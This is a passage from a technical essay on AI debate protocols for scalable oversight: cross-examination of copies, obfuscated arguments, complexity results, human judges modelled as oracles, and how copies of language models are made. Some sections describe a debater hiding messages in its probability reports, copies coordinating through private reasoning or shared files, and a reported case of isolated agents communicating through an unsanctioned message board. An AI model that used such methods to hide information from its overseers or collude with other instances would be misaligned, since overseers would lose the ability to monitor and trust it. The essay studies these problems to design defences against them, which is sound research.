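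One proposed fix was to allow only yes-or-no questions and let Alice win outright if Bob and his partner disagree, so that her own partner would have nothing to guess. But Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might easily answer it differently. Bob and his partner could also agree beforehand to answer yes to everything. A reader suggested asking one of them, chosen at random, the opposite question, so that always answering yes would produce a contradiction. Another replied that Alice could word her question so that a yes helps her case.

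Reducing everything to yes or no also has a drawback. If Bob answers "dog" and his partner answers "canine", a person can see that they agree and can notice when a small difference in wording matters.

### What the trials showed

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They give no accuracy figure for debates that used it, and do not claim to have reached their target of 90%. Most of the trials took place within the team, which was still finding failures easily and changing the rules in response. The published evidence consists of worked examples and the researchers' impressions. It gives some reason to think that the method can expose a switch between two meanings, but does not show how much it improved on the same structured debate without copies.

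The researchers listed several other problems, including their instructions to the judge about objections, which they were fairly sure were wrong. If a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was supposed to assume that those objections were probably valid. But a liar with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance of winning, and an honest debater who is well ahead should concede it rather than stake the whole debate on it. The judge would then give too much weight to a poor objection.

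Training could also go wrong if neither AI debater was fully honest. The judge assumes that one of them is, and might not reliably favour the less dishonest of two liars, which would leave the systems no gradual path towards honesty. A reader thought that the more blatant liar would usually be caught first, which would give the systems some incentive to become more honest, but only if judges punished errors that turned out to be irrelevant. Another worry for training was that there was no stable equilibrium between teams of copies.

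Barnes and colleagues gave most weight to arguments too large for either debater to understand. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano returned to this problem in *Debate update*, now calling it "obfuscated arguments". Questioning copies does not help an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is.

### How the NEXP claim spread

Later writers usually cite the complexity result without the conditions. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compares proposals for supervising AI systems, lists debate with cross-examination at NEXP and links to the OpenAI proof. He counts a proposal as reaching a complexity class if a person limited to polynomial time has a strategy that makes the optimal system answer every problem in the class correctly. He warns that the proofs in the post give only lower bounds, so the proposals could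 be stronger than listed. He also argues that some other proposals can reach every problem a computer can solve at all, if messages may contain pointers to texts of unlimited length.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among the alternative debate protocols in its research agenda on complexity theory, and credits it to Barnes and Christiano. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) repeats that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and adds that methods from the theory of interactive proofs apply to problems precise enough to check exactly. The OpenAI team, by contrast, had chosen its physics puzzles because it was fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to study less exact reasoning, where people can disagree about what "the iceberg" means.

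## Copies in protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The comments on Hubinger's 2020 post include the objection that no physical machine can play optimally on problems in EXP or NEXP. This objection applies to all of these results. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and far longer than the age of the universe for 2²⁰⁰. If no real debater can compute the table that the honest side is supposed to know, it is unclear what a theorem about optimal play implies for AI systems.

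One reply is that the theorems are analogies, as Irving and colleagues called theirs, and that many useful tasks are much smaller than the hardest problems in these classes. This reply helps only if an honest debater can win without doing much more work than the task requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) warn in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a protocol designed for unlimited debaters might force an honest language model to search through every possible solution.

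Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments shows that equal computing power is not enough for honesty to win. This counts against another reply, that honesty might still win if both debaters are copies of the same system, because the liar would then have no more computing power than the honest debater.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a long, flawed argument in which neither debater can find the flaw, though both know there is one. *Debate update* gives an example about factoring, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* retells it. Suppose x is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, and the debate is about whether x is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that it is not. But the test does not produce the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

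Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the interval he picks into ten smaller ones, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge divides x by that number, finds a remainder and rules for Alice. Even if Bob knows how many digits x's two prime factors have, his chance of arriving at one of them is below one in 10³⁰⁰.

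The judge cannot simply reject arguments of this form, because if x were prime, an honest Alice could divide the numbers the same way and make the same claims, and they would all be true.

Cross-examination does not help Bob here. Under the OpenAI rules, he can catch a debater who changes an answer to suit the attack, but Alice has no reason to change hers. Whichever interval Bob asks about, every copy of her replies that it contains no factor, so the copies never contradict each other. Their answers form a fixed table with a false entry. Bob could find such an entry in the argument for NEXP because he had unlimited computing power, but with limited power he can't. Questioning an earlier copy of Alice doesn't help either, because it knows no more about the factors than a later one.

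The problem is not confined to number theory. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation*, such arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's trials of debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by limiting how much work an honest debater may need to do. If a computation takes T steps, the honest debater must be able to win in about T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They call such a debate doubly efficient because the judge's work must be small too.

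The computation may depend on human judgement, for example on whether a clause in a contract is clear. The theory treats this judgement as a black box. The judge asks real people questions, and the number of questions must not grow with T. The debaters predict what people would answer, and the proofs assume that these predictions are accurate.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, applying the single-step check from open debate to the whole computation is enough. Alice writes out the computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on.

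An honest Bob can find any error by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where Alice's record differs from his. The trick with the intervals no longer works, because a procedure that tried every possible factor would take far too many steps for Alice to write out. If the agreed procedure is the Miller–Rabin test, she has to write out a run of it, and Bob can check each step.

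Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this debate with cross-examination, although nobody in it questions a copy. Their definition of cross-examination lets participants question independent copies of the debaters and also lets the judge read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. This protocol uses only the selective reading. When the judge must read the whole debate, they use the halving method of open debate, which requires the judge to read descriptions of the machine's whole memory.

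Alice may also propose a solution, such as a plan with a justification for each part, and defend it in the same way. The protocol therefore covers problems whose answers or solutions a person could check given enough time, which correspond to P and NP. Both classes are provably smaller than NEXP. In the NEXP protocols, copies were useful because they fixed in place a proof too long to write down. Here Alice can put her whole argument on record before Bob attacks it, so copies aren't needed to keep it fixed.

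But writing everything out takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation* gives the example of an AI programmer, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works so that the record already contains an answer to any plausible criticism.

### What a judge can settle by reading a few bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* also uses "cross-examination" to mean only this check on a single step, and its protocol has no separate copies. In the paper's main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that judges who read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the judge use a polynomially long text prepared in advance for all questions of the same length.

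The limit follows from counting the places where a judge might look. The first bit it reads determines where it looks next, so there are at most two places for its second bit, four for its third and so on. A judge that reads c log₂ n bits therefore has fewer than nᶜ possible places to look. The debaters can leave out any round that the judge would never look at, which cuts the debate to polynomial length. The judge's whole procedure also fits in a table of polynomial size.

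The same counting shows that the judge needs at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. An example is whether the question contains an odd number of ones. With fewer, at least one bit of the question would go unread in every debate. Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps, because a judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not resolve the objection about physical machines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

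### A random number from two copies

People often disagree, for instance about whether a scientific study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a second protocol for human answers that vary, as they would if the judge asked a person picked at random each time. The computation then has no single correct record for Bob to compare with Alice's. Instead, Alice states a probability at each step, and each round produces one bit of the record:

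1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1. Neither copy knows the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict. If he stops it, the judge asks many people the disputed question and rules for Alice unless the share of yes answers is too far from p.

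Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the copies pick 0.62 and 0.81. The total is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1. If Alice could choose her own number after seeing Bob's 0.81, she could get a 0 by choosing 0.05, because the total of 0.86 is above 0.75. She could state every probability truthfully and still steer the computation to the verdict she wanted. Bob would have no grounds for a dispute, since the judge only checks probabilities.

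Separate copies prevent this. If one copy picks its number uniformly at random and the other copy doesn't know it, the result is uniformly random whatever the other copy picks. An honest debater on either side therefore makes the draw fair without trusting the opponent.

The copies have a much smaller role here than under the OpenAI rules. They act as a fair coin, and nobody uses them to find out what Alice meant or to hold her to an earlier answer. A trusted source of random numbers would work just as well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one in a version of the proof that they wrote in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

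### How many people the judge must ask

The number of people the judge must ask in a dispute depends on how much small errors in human answers affect the outcome. The Lipschitz constant K measures this effect. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than Kδ. A procedure that asks one randomly chosen person and reports the answer has a K of about 1. A procedure that asks n people and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd can have a K of about n, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

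In a dispute, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers about one step, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. At a minute each, 166 people would need a year of full-time work to give them. The number of answers does not grow with the length of the computation, but it grows with the square of K, so K = 2 would require about 80 million.

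The number is so large because the judge must detect very small differences. It rules against Alice if the share of yes answers differs from her probability by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 for K = 1. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Suppose Alice says that three in four people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the judge found that 74.8% did, it would have to rule against her.

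The number of answers required is so high partly because the proof uses a loose estimate. The judge's measured share must be accurate to within 1/(8d) at least 49 times in 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, guarantees this with about 3.3 million answers, which is still impractical. The Lean version has different constants, which the authors advise readers to trust when in doubt.

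Even with all these answers, the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise this to 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend to ask people only during training. Afterwards, users would accept Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

### Hidden messages in accurate reports

Because the judge tolerates small errors, Alice can choose among slightly different probabilities without losing the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes the same protocol and problems, and shows that she can use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the verdict.

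In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the hidden message is that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Alice can send one such yes-or-no message by shifting every probability she states by a small amount Δ, up for yes and down for no. If Δ is below 1/(16d), which is 1/2,400 for K = 1, an honest Bob will hardly ever stop the debate. Alice's chance of winning stays within one and a half percentage points of the probability that the computation gives a yes.

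Each bit of the record gives the judge little information about the message, but the total grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge could work out most of the message. With Δ close to 1/2,400, this would take on the order of six million steps.

The copies reduce the leak but do not eliminate it. With a fair random number, Alice can only make 1s slightly more or less frequent, whereas if she controlled the number, she could choose every bit and spell out a message.

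Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds. This would expose a constant bias, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. The check detects a bias of 1/(d√W) or more, so detecting a bias of 1/2,400 would take a window of 256 rounds. An Alice with a bias this large would win at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with the right answer would still win at least 60%. However, the judge needs human answers for every round in the window, and smaller biases still go undetected.

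### Estimating the risk of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a different remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which Alice doesn't have to write everything out. She divides her claim into q smaller ones, as in the argument about factors. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that claim in the same way, and this repeats until the last level, where the judge relies on human judgement.

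At each level, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she got it wrong. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same at the next level, it will be off by at most a hundredth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob never has to find the flaw.

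The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. He needs more computing power than she has, by a factor that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims Alice divides a claim into. For ten smaller claims, this part of the factor is about a billion, so Alice may divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

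Bob can also cast doubt on an honest Alice's true conclusion by making small errors in the probabilities he gives to many of her claims. If the conclusion needs all ten of her claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance, the conclusion looks doubtful even though no single estimate is far off. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

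For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, which gives ρ = 4. If all q claims must be true, as in the search for factors, ρ = q, the worst possible value. Alice's possible gains grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next, so that catching Bob in an error late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.

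If Alice is right but knows only an unstable argument, she loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one and rejects both. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

The theorem covers problems for which both yes and no answers have proofs that take polynomial time to check with the help of human judgement. It also requires that Alice know a stable way to divide up the proof and be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up.

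This protocol relies on separate questioning at its last level, where the judge needs a few bits of the proof behind Alice's claims, which she has not written out. The protocol obtains each bit from Alice without showing her the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust it to the claim under discussion, and all her answers have to come from a single proof. If she could see the debate, she could give inconsistent answers, like the Alice who remembered the judge's questions about the three towns and gave the same town different colours.

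This is cross-examination as the OpenAI rules define it, and the proof that Alice cannot benefit from dishonesty depends on it. However, the hidden proof that Alice is questioned about has only polynomial length. Questioning a copy saves Alice from writing it out and the judge from reading it, but does not let the judge decide problems outside PSPACE.

### Picking a claim at random

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. It also allows Bob's strategy to depend on Alice's, so he would have to keep adapting to her during training. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same problems. Its guarantee holds for every question, and honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does.

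In this protocol, Alice commits to an answer for each smaller claim, and Bob picks one at random. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false claim from the 66 at random, even if he doesn't know which papers she has misrepresented.

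If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob would find it only one time in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win at once if he shows that the sensitivity of her argument exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Prover-estimator debate uses the same measure of sensitivity, which theorists call fractional block sensitivity. Bob can compute it with a linear program, and the solution also gives how often he should pick each claim.

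If Alice lies, Bob catches her within d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least one in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, and about 4,700 runs would catch a lying Alice with 99% probability. Each run needs one human judgement, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. These figures assume that people always give the same answer to the same question, so they are not directly comparable with the 19.9 million answers for the case where human judgement varies.

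Li and colleagues' protocol uses no separate copies. In their model, human judgement alone settles each claim at the last level. Alice supplies no hidden proof that she could change to suit the path of the debate, so the judge doesn't need to question her separately.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better on a given argument. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ, counting those that Bob predicts. The protocol in which Alice writes everything out needs only one question to a real person, but its debaters have to work through the entire argument. The lower bound assumes that Bob and the judge can use human judgement only by asking questions, so a protocol that needs fewer judgements would have to exploit something about how people arrive at them.

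## Which proofs still hold when the judge is a person

Li and colleagues' lower bound assumes that anyone can ask a person a question but nobody has a program that computes the person's answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) explains the model behind this assumption, which treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the judge and both debaters can question and that answers yes or no in one step. A debater's questions stand for predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

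Human judgement is presumably a computation too, as Brown-Cohen and Irving accept, so some program for it should exist in principle. The model leaves this program out because nobody has it. Leaving it out also makes the results more general, because a theorem that relativises holds for any black box the parties consult, and therefore for any person, whatever that person believes.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation that includes human judgements among its steps. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give the wrong answer. In that case, even a perfect protocol would only produce the same wrong answer faster.

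### Why polynomials need the program

In several of the earlier protocols, the judge treats its checks as polynomials and evaluates them at random points such as x = 50, y = 10. This is easy when the check is a formula. A person can say whether a contract is clear, but can't judge one whose first bit is 50, because every bit of a real contract is 0 or 1.

The polynomial still exists when the answers come from a person. If the person's answers to the one-bit questions 0 and 1 are O(0) and O(1), the low-degree extension is (1 − x) × O(0) + x × O(1). In the field of 101 elements, its value at x = 50 is 52 × O(0) + 50 × O(1), which the judge can find by asking both questions. For n-bit questions, the value is a weighted sum of all 2ⁿ answers. If no coordinate of the point is 0 or 1, every weight is non-zero, so changing any one answer changes the value. For 100-bit texts, which are about a dozen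 letters long, the judge would have to ask about 10³⁰ questions.

### One expert is no longer enough

One untrusted expert is enough for a coin-tossing judge to decide every problem in PSPACE. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs, and its proof uses the sum-check. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that the equality fails relative to almost every oracle, or black box. If independent coin tosses determine the black box's answers, the equality holds with probability zero.

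The test problem is whether the black box outputs yes for an odd number of n-bit strings. A machine with little memory can solve it by going through all the strings and recording only whether the number of yes outputs so far is odd or even. If n = 100 and a judge asks the black box at most a million questions, at least one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings must have less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of being asked about.

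Suppose the number of yes answers is odd and the expert convinces the judge of this. Changing the black box's answer on that one string makes the number even, but the expert can argue exactly as before, and the judge will almost certainly not notice the change. The judge therefore accepts the false claim with nearly the same probability as the true one, and must be unreliable for at least one of the two black boxes. Chang and colleagues pair up black boxes in this way to show that any given judge fails on at least a third of them at each large enough n. The chance that it succeeds at every n is zero.

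The same problem is easy with an opponent. Alice and Bob halve the count at each step, as they did with primes, and after 100 steps they disagree about a single string, which the judge checks by asking the oracle.

Chang and colleagues prove the same failure for a simpler kind of claim, that none of exponentially many possible faults is present. A single expert cannot reliably establish such claims to a judge who can examine the black box only by asking it questions. One expert would again be enough for PSPACE, relative to every oracle, if the judge only had to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below it. But the gap between those probabilities could then be far too small to notice.

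### Irving's heuristic

Irving wrote in 2022 that interactive proof schemes for supervising AI are interesting only if they relativise, and he developed the argument in a post of June 2025. The judges in AI safety are people, who look like oracles because we can question them but cannot write them out as circuits. Taken at face value, IP = PSPACE suggests that a second debater is unnecessary, but that result does not relativise. He concludes that with a human judge, PSPACE requires two competing debaters.

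By 2025, Irving was calling this a heuristic, and there are good reasons not to treat it as a law. Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed the hypothesis named in the title of Chang and colleagues' paper, that whatever holds relative to almost every oracle also holds without one. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample. Human judgement also has much more structure than random answers. Someone who finds a contract clear will usually still find it clear after a harmless change of wording. A protocol that used this structure might work for people even though it fails for a random black box. Irving says an exception to his heuristic could be good news, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger.

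A protocol can also relativise and still fail in practice. The oracle represents human intuition but not the shortcuts that an AI system has learned, so Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle for those. The second oracle can answer some questions that people can't. Suppose a program consults it 1,000 times, and each answer stands for 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Alice could write out all million steps, or she could write out the 1,000 answers and expand only the one that Bob disputes, which makes about 2,000 steps in all. The shorter method fails if one answer is false and neither debater knows which, as in the obfuscated argument about factors.

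Brown-Cohen and Irving considered using a copy of Alice to expose such an argument. Bob chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Because Bob knows the factors, he can prove a false answer wrong. One reader objected that the copy could say it doesn't know. That answer should count against Alice only if Bob's problem is as hard as hers, and nobody had found a useful way to define that. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't create a suitable test question whose answer he knows.

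### Open debate with a human judge

Open debate passes Irving's test. Suppose Alice claims that there is a proposal x such that, for every objection y, there is a reply z that a reader would find convincing. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge asks the reader. The game works the same way whether a formula or a person makes the final check. The backtracking search that shows that open debate stays within PSPACE also still works, if it consults the reader as an oracle wherever the judge would.

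*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states this equality for every oracle, provided that questions to the oracle fit into polynomial memory. Some such limit is unavoidable, because the judge could not write down an exponentially long question.

The equality also depends on the judge reading the whole debate. For ordinary PSPACE problems, a judge who tosses coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of a suitably encoded debate. Russell and Sundaram prove that this fails relative to a random oracle, where, for any fixed k, a judge who reads about nᵏ bits cannot even settle all NP problems. Their test problem is whether the oracle accepts some text of length n²ᵏ, and a judge who reads so little cannot learn which text to ask about.

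The same difficulty arises with people. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge can decide a dispute by reading a few dozen bits because the disputed step is an elementary logical operation. But if the disputed step is a person's verdict on a scientific study, that person has to read the study.

### An opponent can replace the missing program

Koller and Megiddo's limit on private questioning holds relative to every oracle, because a computer with exponential time can still build the game tree and consult the oracle wherever the judge would.

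Feige and Kilian's proof that the judge can reach EXP is harder to adapt to a human judge, because it uses low-degree extensions. Their theorem concerns known programs, but Kol and Raz's version of the protocol needs only a small change to work with a person. The bottom row of the protocol's table contains the original question, and the person's answers to all questions of up to m bits can be added next to it, where m is polynomial in the length of the original question. The rest of the table is then an ordinary computation that looks up answers in that row.

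The judge can no longer evaluate the bottom row's extension alone, since the row holds exponentially many human answers. But it only needs to do so if Alice and Bob give different values at a point there, and they can then settle the dispute by halving:

1. The judge shows both debaters the point. This is safe because the dispute will decide the game and their earlier replies are already fixed.
2. The value is a weighted sum of the row's entries. Each debater splits the sum into two halves and states the value of each half.
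3. The debaters must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half in the same way and continue until they disagree about a single entry.
4. If the entry is a human answer, the judge asks the person that question. The debater whose value was false loses.

The honest debater always wins this dispute, and the judge asks the person at most one question. Privately questioning two opponents can therefore let a human judge decide problems in EXP, as long as the computation's questions to the person are short and the person answers them consistently. The honest debater must also predict exponentially many human answers, which the theory allows under optimal play.

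### Partners compared with copies

An example shows why partners and copies differ. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe every possible legal case, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Alice claims that each case can be given a ruling so that a certain person would find the rulings fair for any two cases that differ in a single fact. There are about 6 × 10³¹ such pairs. The list of rulings is an exponentially long proof, so this is a NEXP problem that involves human judgement.

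If Alice and her partner Carol answer in separate rooms, the judge can make them stick to one list. But if the person would object to only one pair, a judge who picks pairs at random will almost certainly miss it. Babai and colleagues solve this problem for known programs by combining all the checks into one sum, which requires a polynomial for each check. Nobody has a polynomial for the person's sense of fairness. Alice and Carol could supply values for one, but they could agree on false values, and there is no opponent to dispute them.

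A cleverer proof can't remove this problem in general, because the theorem MIP = NEXP itself fails Irving's test. It fails for the oracle that Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser built, and Chang and colleagues' results extend the failure to almost every oracle.

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, Bob can question copies of Alice, and the method involves no polynomials. He knows what the copies will answer and can predict the person's verdicts, so he names the unfair pair. Copies of Alice state the two rulings, and the judge asks the person about them.

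The same method works for the long computation in the OpenAI argument if each step may include a short question to a person. The copies' answers form a table that also records these questions and the person's replies. Suppose the only error in the table is a reply that the person would not give. Bob leads the debate to that step, and Alice has to state its question and reply. If she states them as they appear in the table, the judge asks the person and finds the error. If she changes the question to suit the reply, Bob can quote a copy's answer that contradicts hers.

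The argument for NEXP therefore still holds with a human judge. In his 2025 post, Irving likewise concludes that competition and questions to copies together make the result relativise. He notes that this result requires a much stronger assumption than the theorem about partners, because both debaters must play optimally. The argument also still requires that Alice's copies keep no secrets from Bob.

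An older game has much the same structure. Babai and colleagues recount that Janos Simon and Pekka Orponen studied a game in which a fixed table supports a yes answer against an all-powerful opponent, and showed that it corresponds exactly to NEXP. Babai and colleagues proved that a judge's random questions can replace the opponent. The proof of IP = PSPACE likewise uses coin tosses to replace the opponent in the formula game. Both replacements require a program for the judge's checks, and without one the judge needs an opponent who knows where to look.

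### When the checks are written as code

When a check is written entirely as code, such as a formal proof verifier or a software test suite, the judge can use the polynomial methods. By questioning two provers separately, it can then verify answers to any problem in NEXP, without assuming that anyone is trying to expose a lie. Irving limits his heuristic to judges who resemble people and accepts that other techniques may apply where a stronger verifier is available.

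If programs take over much of the work of supervising AI, fewer protocols will need to relativise. The human part of a check may also be small enough to complete in advance. If a check can raise only 200 questions of judgement, people can answer them all and put the answers into the code. Irving's heuristic matters when a check could raise more questions than people could answer in advance, as with the 2¹⁰⁰ legal cases.

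Another option is a trained model that predicts human verdicts. The model is a program with known parameters, so in principle its calculation can be turned into polynomials. The proof would then guarantee only that the result follows from the model's verdicts, and would not correct any mistakes the model makes about what people think.

Even with code, the polynomial methods require the honest side to evaluate sums over encoded tables, which may have little to do with how it found its answer. Irving raised this point about prover-estimator debate, which accepts only stable arguments. Encoding a problem as polynomials over a finite field would create plenty of independent evidence for any true claim, and so make its argument stable. Irving calls this one of the "silly things" that the protocol has to exclude. The protocol excludes it by requiring Alice to know how to answer every smaller claim.

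Code can also check only what someone has specified. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what users want. To decide whether users would object to the program's behaviour in any of 2¹⁰⁰ situations, the judge again depends on a debater who can point to a situation where they would.

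## Separate copies and rewinding with language models: assumptions and experiments

People cannot supply the earlier copies of themselves that the 2019 rules call for. Making an earlier copy of a language model takes one step because of how the model produces text.

A language model is a program that reads a text, called its context, and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and left unchanged during a debate. The context is the model's only record of the debate unless the operator adds another form of memory. To rewind a debater to round 2, the operator deletes everything after round 2 from the context, adds a question and runs the model again. To copy the debater,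 the operator runs the same weights on the same context a second time.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models weigh conflicting sources, uses this method for every question. Each request contains a single question and all the information the model needs, with no earlier answers or reasoning. The model therefore makes its final choice without access to its earlier answer about which source was reliable.

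Copies are also cheap. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that sampled debates in bulk in 2026, estimates that 52,500 calls to the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500, or roughly one cent each. Putting a question to ten copies would cost about ten cents.

### Where to cut the memory

Suppose a language model in a debate defends an inventor's claim that a box produces electricity forever. A lamp plugged into the box lights up, which convinces the judge, who knows little physics. The opponent can't explain why perpetual motion is impossible in terms the judge understands. Instead, the opponent asks a copy of the model, with its memory of the box wiped, whether a machine can give out energy forever without taking any in, and the copy answers no. The judge still doesn't understand the physics, but can see that the model gives a different answer when it has a side to defend.

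The context of a copy made under the OpenAI rules would still contain the instruction to defend the box, so the copy might keep defending it. But only a copy that remembers the debate can say what the debater meant by a phrase it had just used. For example, a copy with no memory of the iceberg argument couldn't say whether "the iceberg" included the air. The operator therefore has to decide how much of the context to keep based on the question.

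If both debaters run on the same weights, fully wiping either one produces the same copy, so the copy's answer is only the model's default and doesn't represent either debater. That default may be wrong, because an honest debater who has worked through a long calculation can reach a true conclusion that a fresh copy would reject. The opponent could then present the copy's hasty answer as a contradiction.

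Even if a wiped copy would honestly answer the original question without a debate, there is a case for cross-examination because it can keep models honest during training. If debaters lose when their answers change with the context, a debater who answers honestly everywhere has an advantage, because it has no reason to change its answers. This pressure doesn't correct a model that is sincerely mistaken, or one that has learned to tell the same lie in every context. It is also hard to apply to long arguments, where someone has to decide which differences count as contradictions and how heavily to penalize each.

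Consistent answers can also mislead. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Copies of the debater would confirm each claim.

### What copies may share

The theorems allow copies to agree on a plan before the questioning starts. A language model's weights can hold this plan. Training may teach a debater to deny that any interval contains a factor, and every copy will then deny it because they all share the same weights. Separate questioning still works in theory, because it only requires that no copy knows what the judge or the opponent has asked the others.

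The 2019 argument excludes shared secrets, but current models can easily have them, because many write out private reasoning before they reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) hide each debater's reasoning from the judge and the other debater. A liar could use such reasoning to choose at random where to hide its flaw, as in the ring of towns, and every copy made afterwards would know the location.

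The operator could delete the private reasoning before making copies, but the copies might then not know what the debater meant. The operator could instead show the reasoning to the opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) do this for one step of the debates in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, letting both debaters read why the critic took its side.

A copy can also learn about the later debate from the question it is asked. In the argument for NEXP, Bob asks for one bit of one state, so the copy learns only which bit he wants. A question in ordinary language may reveal much more. If the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air, a copy of the liar can guess that an attack on this phrase is coming. If the question also mentions water spilling over the rim, the copy may work out which step is under attack and choose the meaning that protects it. A dishonest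 questioner can also put false hints in a question to mislead an honest copy. A fixed form for questions, such as "Does X include Y?", would limit both the information revealed and the false hints.

Deleting the context wipes a copy's memory only if the model has stored nothing elsewhere. Some chat products save notes about earlier conversations, and coding agents may share files. A debater could record its latest position in such a file, where an earlier copy could read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

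In a text-only debate, the operator can withhold tools and stored memory from the copies. Each copy then computes its reply from its own text and its own random numbers, so the copies can't produce the correlated answers that no-signalling provers can.

### When honest copies disagree

Honest copies of a real model can give different answers by chance. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about the same scientific paper eight times, each time in a new context. The researchers scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 for identical texts, and the average over all pairs of runs was 0.664. Answers about the data used in the scientific paper averaged 0.750, and answers to questions that asked for an explanation scored lower.

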